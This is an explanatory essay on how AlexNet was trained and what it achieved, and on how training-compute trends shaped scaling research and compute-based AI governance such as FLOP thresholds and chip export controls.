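Krizhevsky and colleagues chose the function f that each unit applies to its sum to speed up training. Many earlier networks used the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends, where the error signal fades and a unit hardly learns. They instead used the rectified linear unit, which computes f(x) = max(0, x) and has a slope of 1 for every positive input.

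A four-layer convolutional network with rectified linear units reached a training error of 25% on CIFAR-10 six times faster than the same network with hyperbolic tangents. The speedup varies between networks, but if it were the same for AlexNet, the five to six days of training would have taken about a month with hyperbolic tangents. Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked rectified linear units as the most important of the network's unusual features, ahead of the use of two GPUs.

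A network with 60 million weights can memorise much of a training set of 1.2 million images. The team used two main methods to prevent this, one of which was to alter the images. The program shrank and cropped each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, then trained the network on a random patch of 224 by 224 pixels, sometimes mirrored, which gives 2,048 versions of every picture. It also varied the colours slightly. The CPU prepared each batch while the GPUs trained on the previous one, so the alterations took no extra time.

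The other method, dropout, switches off each unit in the first two fully connected layers with probability 0.5 every time the network sees a training image. A unit then can't rely on particular other units being active, so it has to learn something useful in combination with many different sets of units. At test time all the units are on and the program halves their outputs. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, which was easier to accept on fast hardware.

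### The result

The Toronto team won with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. The winning figure came from averaging the predictions of seven networks.

| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% |
| Five networks averaged | 16.4% |
| Seven networks averaged, two of them pretrained on a larger ImageNet release | 15.3% |
| Runner-up | 26.2% |

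This pretraining used labelled images, unlike the unsupervised pretraining at Stanford. Russakovsky and colleagues list 16.4% as the team's score with the contest's own training data, so it is the fairer figure to compare with the runner-up's. A single network was still 8 points ahead of the runner-up. The other four teams scored between 27.0% and 34.5%.

The team also tested a single network on the 2010 contest's images, and its error was 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for that year's winner.

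### How much computing AlexNet took

One multiply-add is two FLOP. The backward pass does two sets of products to the forward pass's one, so the total is three times the forward pass. Training went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times, so the total is:

724 million × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* gives the same figure from an almost identical count. Its second method, based on the training time and an assumed third of the cards' peak speed, gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷.

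Five and a half days is about 475,000 seconds, so the two cards together averaged roughly 10¹² FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* lists a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s for each card. Training therefore ran at about 31% of the combined peak, close to OpenAI's assumption.

The Swiss group had measured speedups of 10 to 60 times per card for its convolutional networks. At those ratios, one CPU would have needed between 110 and 660 days to do the work of two cards. This rough estimate relies on comparisons with a CPU program that nobody had tuned by hand. Intel's team had reached 94 billion FLOP/s on a four-core CPU for matrix multiplication. If a program could have sustained that rate throughout training, the run would have taken about 58 days.

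Krizhevsky spent a year retraining the network, enough time for about 66 runs of five and a half days but only six of 58 days. A 58-day run would have been manageable if he had needed only one.

### Whether GPUs were necessary

Google had shown another way to get enough computing power. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion weights on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total. They ran five copies of the network at once, each spread over 169 machines and trained on its own share of the data. The copies sent weight updates to central servers without waiting for one another, so one slow machine did not hold up the rest.

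The network trained for three days on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. One of its units could then distinguish faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "not a face".

Andrew Ng, who worked on that project and on the Stanford GPU study of 2009, then helped repeat the experiment with graphics cards. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) used ordinary servers, each with four GeForce GTX 680 cards. One team member worked for Nvidia.

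| | Google's CPU system | Three GPU servers | Sixteen GPU servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
| Weights | 1 billion | 1 to 1.8 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Training time | 3 days | A couple of days | About 3 days |
| Best unit at detecting faces | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |

The networks were similar but not identical. The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013), citing Wired, put the cost at about $1 million for Google's equipment and $20,000 for the GPU system. The article gives the $20,000 figure for the 16-server version, but that works out to only about $310 per graphics card, including the servers and the network. The figure more plausibly refers to the three-server version.

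Linking GPUs in different machines was hard. Coates and colleagues calculated that sending a gigabyte of weights over ordinary Ethernet would take at least 8 seconds, while a GPU could process a training image in milliseconds, so they bought a much faster network, Infiniband. Krizhevsky avoided the problem by keeping both cards in one computer.

Google won the 2014 contest with GoogLeNet, a network with 22 layers and a top-5 error of 6.7%. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) states that Google trained the network only on CPUs and estimates that a few high-end GPUs could have trained it within a week. Nvidia (2015) later wrote that Google had actually trained it on such GPUs within a week. Google did not publish the training time. *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016) reports that a single GPU took 21 days to train a version of GoogLeNet.

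So a company with a large data centre could train a contest-winning network without GPUs. Two graduate students could not have borrowed a thousand machines for a year of experiments, but two GTX 580s cost about $600, based on Epoch AI's figure of around $300 each.

### Data, methods and hardware

Krizhevsky and colleagues measured how much several of their choices reduced the error. Top-1 error counts an image as wrong unless the program's first guess is correct.

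| Change | Reduction in top-1 error, points | Reduction in top-5 error, points |
|---|---|---|
| Two cards instead of a roughly half-sized network on one | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Scaling down a unit's output when units in neighbouring maps are strongly active | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Letting the squares used in max-pooling overlap | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Varying the colours of training images | More than 1 | Not reported |
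| Averaging five networks | 2.6 | 1.8 |

All of these are much smaller than the 8-point gap between a single network and the runner-up. The half-sized network needed only one card. If its disadvantage carried over to the 2012 images, it would have had an error rate of about 19.4% and still won easily.

The table doesn't include results for training on a tenth of the images or without GPUs, so it can't show how much data, methods and hardware each contributed. Other evidence suggests that none of the three was enough alone. The other entrants had the same 1.2 million photographs. In 2011, a University of Amsterdam team used a GPU to train a classifier on hand-designed features and won that year's task of locating objects, but its error in naming them was 31.0%. Convolutional networks dated from the 1980s, but for most of the time since then nobody had both enough labelled photographs and enough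 computing power to train a large one.

Google's experiment shows how much the methods mattered. Le and colleagues also trained their network on an ImageNet release with about 9 million images in 10,000 categories, and its first guess was right 19.2% of the time. A version of AlexNet with one extra layer reached 32.6% on the same release. The two groups split the images differently, but this affects scores only slightly. Google's network probably did worse partly because it learned separate filters for every position in the image, so it had far more weights to learn from the same images.

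Krizhevsky and colleagues were only partly right to expect their results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". More computing clearly helped, but so did better network design. In the 2014 contest, Oxford's VGG network needed 15.5 billion multiply-adds per image, 21 times as many as AlexNet, but came second to GoogLeNet, which needed 1.43 billion, less than a tenth of VGG's total. GoogLeNet had 7 million weights, about a ninth of AlexNet's.

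The chips available in 2012 could also have supported far larger projects. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million GTX 580s, costing about $5 billion, could have done 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, about 200 million times AlexNet's total. The estimate involves guesses about how fast the cards could communicate, and nobody in 2012 had a reason to spend that much.

### Who came first

Jürgen Schmidhuber has long argued that his Swiss group deserves credit for the breakthrough because its GPU-trained convolutional networks won image-recognition contests before AlexNet. The dates support him, since the group published its program in 2011 and beat human volunteers at reading traffic signs that August. The AlexNet paper cites the Swiss work and describes its own two-GPU layout as "somewhat similar" to the group's design of several parallel networks. Chellapilla's team had used GPUs for convolutional networks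 earlier, though without comparable results.

Hsu credits the Swiss network with four contest wins but says they were on smaller datasets and did not change the field of computer vision. Hinton reviewed Hsu's text, and the museum produced the release with Google, which owns AlexNet's code, so the account is not neutral. The Swiss group had, however, trained on nearly a million Chinese characters, not many fewer than ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. But it shrank its images to 48 by 48 pixels or less, while AlexNet's had about 22 times as many pixels. Photographs of everyday objects also vary much more than characters or road signs. No Swiss entry appears in the organisers' lists for 2010 to 2012, so the two programs never competed on ImageNet.

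The Swiss group was probably the first to show that GPU-trained convolutional networks could win contests, but AlexNet seems to have done more to persuade other researchers, since their behaviour changed within a year of its win.

### How quickly other teams followed

Russakovsky and colleagues report that 24 teams entered in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. The "vast majority" of that year's entries used deep convolutional networks, and in 2014 almost all of the 36 teams did. Nine of the 2013 teams beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4%. The Oxford group's error rate fell from 27.0% in 2012, when it used hand-designed features, to 15.2% in 2013. Krizhevsky had released his GPU code publicly, so other teams did not have to write their own.

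The organisers recorded the use of neural networks but not of GPUs. The available figures for GPUs come from Nvidia, in *Deep Learning with GPUs*, a set of slides by its engineer Milakov. A chart shows the share of teams using GPUs rising from 15% to 83% and then 95%, apparently for 2012, 2013 and 2014. The 83% would match 20 of the 24 teams in 2013. Nvidia had an interest in high numbers, and its mistake about GoogLeNet suggests that it may have counted at least one team wrongly, but the organisers' account makes a rapid rise very plausible. Nvidia also encouraged the trend by providing hardware to teams that needed GPUs, which it had been doing for two years by 2015.

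The winning error rate fell to 3.57% in 2015, below a trained human's rate of roughly 5%, and to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers then retired the classification contest.

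## Compute as a driver of AI progress and a means of governing it

Training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on two gaming cards. Researchers later compared that figure with the compute used to train other systems to measure how fast AI's use of compute was growing. Their results became evidence that compute drives AI progress, and later that governments could regulate AI through compute.

### How fast training compute grew

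OpenAI's count of AlexNet's FLOP comes from "AI and Compute" (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017, took 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. A later addendum went back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012. Better chips explained part of the change, but most of it came from researchers learning to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

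Amodei and Hernandez had only 15 systems. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* and found slower growth. They put most systems on one trend and the giant ones that companies began to build in late 2015 on another, which started far higher but rose more slowly. A single line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero starts on the first trend and ends on the second, so it is steeper than either. Sevilla and colleagues admit that they chose the second group by intuition and justified the choice afterwards. They also found no sudden jump in compute around 2012, which suggests that AlexNet's result was more unusual than the amount of computing behind it.

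The 3.4-month doubling trend was a poor forecast. In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, although the trend implied more than ten doublings. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows that language models then made growth fast again.

| Analysis | Systems | Period | Doubling time |
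|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Older well-known results | 1959–2012 | About 2 years |
| OpenAI | Largest runs | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months |

A doubling every 5.2 months is fivefold growth a year. Epoch AI also reports that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year and the performance per dollar of AI chips rises 1.49-fold. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth, so most of the growth comes from spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Developers have also trained for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth since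 2018. Epoch AI expects longer runs to stop adding to growth around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and scaling laws

Cireşan and colleagues had suggested in 2010 that hardware might matter more than algorithms. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), went much further in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He wrote that built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, while computation keeps getting cheaper. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where learned features had replaced hand-designed ones. Sutton expected two kinds of method, search and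 learning, to keep improving with more computation.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws for language models, which showed that each tenfold increase in compute cut a model's prediction error by about a tenth, over many orders of magnitude. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers get the most from a given amount of compute by enlarging the model and its training data together.

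Sutton's essay interprets history without measuring how much compute contributed in any of its cases. Some results listed in OpenAI's 2018 analysis fit the essay's argument less well. The experiments that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used only about 16 times as much compute as AlexNet. Generative adversarial networks, an influential method for producing images, used roughly as much as AlexNet or less.

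### What better methods contributed

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient network as of 2019 in their comparison, matched AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute. It did half as much arithmetic in each pass through the images and needed 22 times fewer passes. The compute required halved every 16 months over seven years, while hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have cut the cost of the same computation 11-fold. If Krizhevsky's cards could have performed as many operations per second on the newer network, they would have finished in about three hours instead of five and a half days.

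The figure of 44 depends on some debatable choices. AlexNet was almost as accurate after 62 of its 90 passes, and counting only those lowers the gain to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the newer networks' learning rates fell, which often made those networks look two to four times more efficient.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" estimated that the effective compute available to the largest experiments, which accounts for better methods, grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Raw compute grew 300,000-fold, and better methods contributed the remaining factor of 25. This comparison makes spending on compute look far more important than better methods, but it credits methods only with reducing the compute needed for an existing ability. It doesn't measure how a better method can make an impossible task possible, even if still expensive. In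 a summary of the study, OpenAI argues that new abilities usually account for more of the conceptual progress than efficiency gains do.

AI Impacts, a group that studies long-run technological trends, concluded in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (2020) that AlexNet did not put the field more than ten years ahead of its earlier trend. The winning error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011. AlexNet cut it by a further 9.4 points using only the contest's training data, which equals about four years of progress at the earlier rate. That is still a large jump, and two contests provide only a weak trend to compare it with.

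In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker questioned whether hardware and methods can be separated, arguing that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if other ideas are better. Convolutional networks, for example, were not practical until hardware was good at multiplying matrices. Her modern example was capsule networks, a proposed alternative to convolutional ones, whose operations run poorly on current chips. Steinkraus and colleagues had also chosen methods to suit the hardware in 2005, when they rejected those that needed too many memory accesses.

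If Hooker is right, the methods Sutton saw winning did so partly because GPUs happened to run them well. The argument is hard to test, since nobody knows how the rejected methods would have done on chips that suited them.

### Separating compute from algorithms in language models

For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with combinations of recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is again about 44-fold, this time over six years.

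Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 21 times AlexNet's total but tiny by current standards, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) points out that many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Someone with little compute could then not discover such improvements or benefit much from them.

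Compute may also drive the search for better algorithms, because researchers need it for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this effect in a model of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Task length and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, if compute growth slows, growth in task length slows proportionally. The model assumes that algorithms could not keep improving rapidly without more compute.

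Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on that assumption. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to a summary by Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the speedup to AI helping the researchers. Including other companies' models lowers the estimated speedup to 1.4 times.

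METR also examined OpenAI data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

The curve doesn't show how much of this came from compute. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and unused computing capacity at once. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to know it is right.

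Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the effects of later training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which also uses compute.

### Why compute looked governable

Many writers had already noted the growth in computing power. Tim Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also examined how chip designs and supply chains affect which AI systems people can build and who can build them.

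*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, developed the policy case. Sastry had helped extend OpenAI's compute trend back to 1959, and Heim was one of Sevilla's co-authors. Unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy, chips are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued that regulators can detect and measure large amounts of compute and deny people access to it, and that only a few companies supply advanced chips. They limited the case to large-scale AI computing and warned that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

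None of this would have helped a regulator to find or stop AlexNet:

- **Detection.** Krizhevsky's two cards drew roughly half a kilowatt, less than many hairdryers, and sat in a bedroom. Today's largest AI data centres approach a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and take about two years to build. Epoch AI puts the largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, the H100 being an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2022.
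- **Exclusion.** Shops sold the GTX 580 to anyone who wanted to play games, so a government could have kept it from AI researchers only by restricting gamers too. AI chips for data centres cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a training cluster needs thousands of them. A government can require a licence for such sales.
- **Measurement.** AlexNet's FLOP are easy to count, but the total would not have singled it out among everything that people did with graphics cards. A present-day frontier run stands out. At the speed AlexNet's cards achieved, 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than 300,000 years.
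- **Few suppliers.** This was already true in 2012, when Nvidia and AMD designed nearly all gaming cards and Nvidia relied on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make its chips. TSMC now makes most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The concentration became useful to regulators once frontier developers needed chips in quantities that no gamer buys.

An observer can see a data centre without knowing what its chips are doing. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier labs. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites.

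### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold applies legal duties to AI models trained with more than a stated number of FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 million times AlexNet's total. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold.

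California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, about 200 million times AlexNet's total, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold. Both laws reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company that trained such a model would be exempt from most of them. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 50 times the EU threshold and five times the one in California and New York.

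### Chip export controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The first rule covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. A year later the government dropped the connection test, and Nvidia designed the H20, with much slower arithmetic. The government has also loosened the controls at times. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

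In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rule that rescinded it also closed a gap that had let Chinese companies, which could not freely import the chips, rent time on them in other countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim was to stop companies from getting around the existing controls in this way.

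Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires a licence for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the second requirement if the exporter reports them.

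Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) puts the limit for "significant" compute at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. A GTX 580 scores about 51, so reaching it would take about 237,000. The rule adds up compute across linked data centres, so a provider cannot stay below the limit by dividing the work between buildings.

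### Whether the thresholds can last

If better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, developers will eventually be able to reach that ability while staying below any fixed compute threshold. At Hernandez and Brown's rate of one halving every 16 months, the requirement falls tenfold in about four and a half years. Their measurements come from image recognition. OpenAI's summary gives a faster example from translation, where the Transformer matched an earlier system with 61 times less compute three years later.

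Hooker raised this objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. In one example, the language model Llama 3 8B, from 2024, outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B, from 2023. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). Falcon had about 22 times as many weights as Llama but used about five times as much training compute, because it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on 15 trillion.

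DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is a harder case for regulators. It performed about as well as leading American models of the time. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion weights for each, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. The company used 2,048 H800s, about 2.7 times the new US limit on remote access. At the same speed per chip, a cluster at that limit would have needed about five months to train the model. The export rule can therefore cover training runs that the EU threshold misses.

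Epoch AI found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This figure measures the cost of using models, and a developer can make a model cheap to run by training it with more compute. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much training a dangerous ability requires, though people sometimes cite such figures to argue against compute thresholds.

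Heim and Leonie Koessler answered the objection in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) by proposing thresholds as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, with the choice of safety measures left to later evaluations. Developers can estimate a model's compute before training begins, outsiders can check it, and compute is expensive enough that small developers rarely come near the threshold. Regulators can examine a harmless model that exceeds the threshold and leave it alone, but the filter misses any dangerous model below it.

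For those models, the reply has to rely on timing. According to OpenAI's summary of the efficiency study, new abilities usually need a lot of compute at first and less later. If that holds, regulators will see a dangerous ability in the largest models first and have some time to prepare. Davidson's point that some improvements work only at large scale also supports this. But at Epoch AI's rate, the largest runs grow tenfold in about 17 months, so a fixed compute threshold soon covers many models that are no longer at the frontier.

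The balance between stages of training is also changing. Each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. GPT-5 broke that pattern in 2025, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which calculates that continuing it would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining. Developers now use reinforcement learning more heavily, and laws that count all training compute still cover it. But they don't count the compute a model uses when it works longer on a question after release.

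OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), therefore proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Loss reflects improvements in methods as well as compute, so efficiency gains would not make a limit on loss outdated in the way they would a limit on compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the idea but noted that models divide up text differently, which makes their losses hard to compare.

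Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss data in response. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Lorica reports two of Anthropic's concerns: companies could get round a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.
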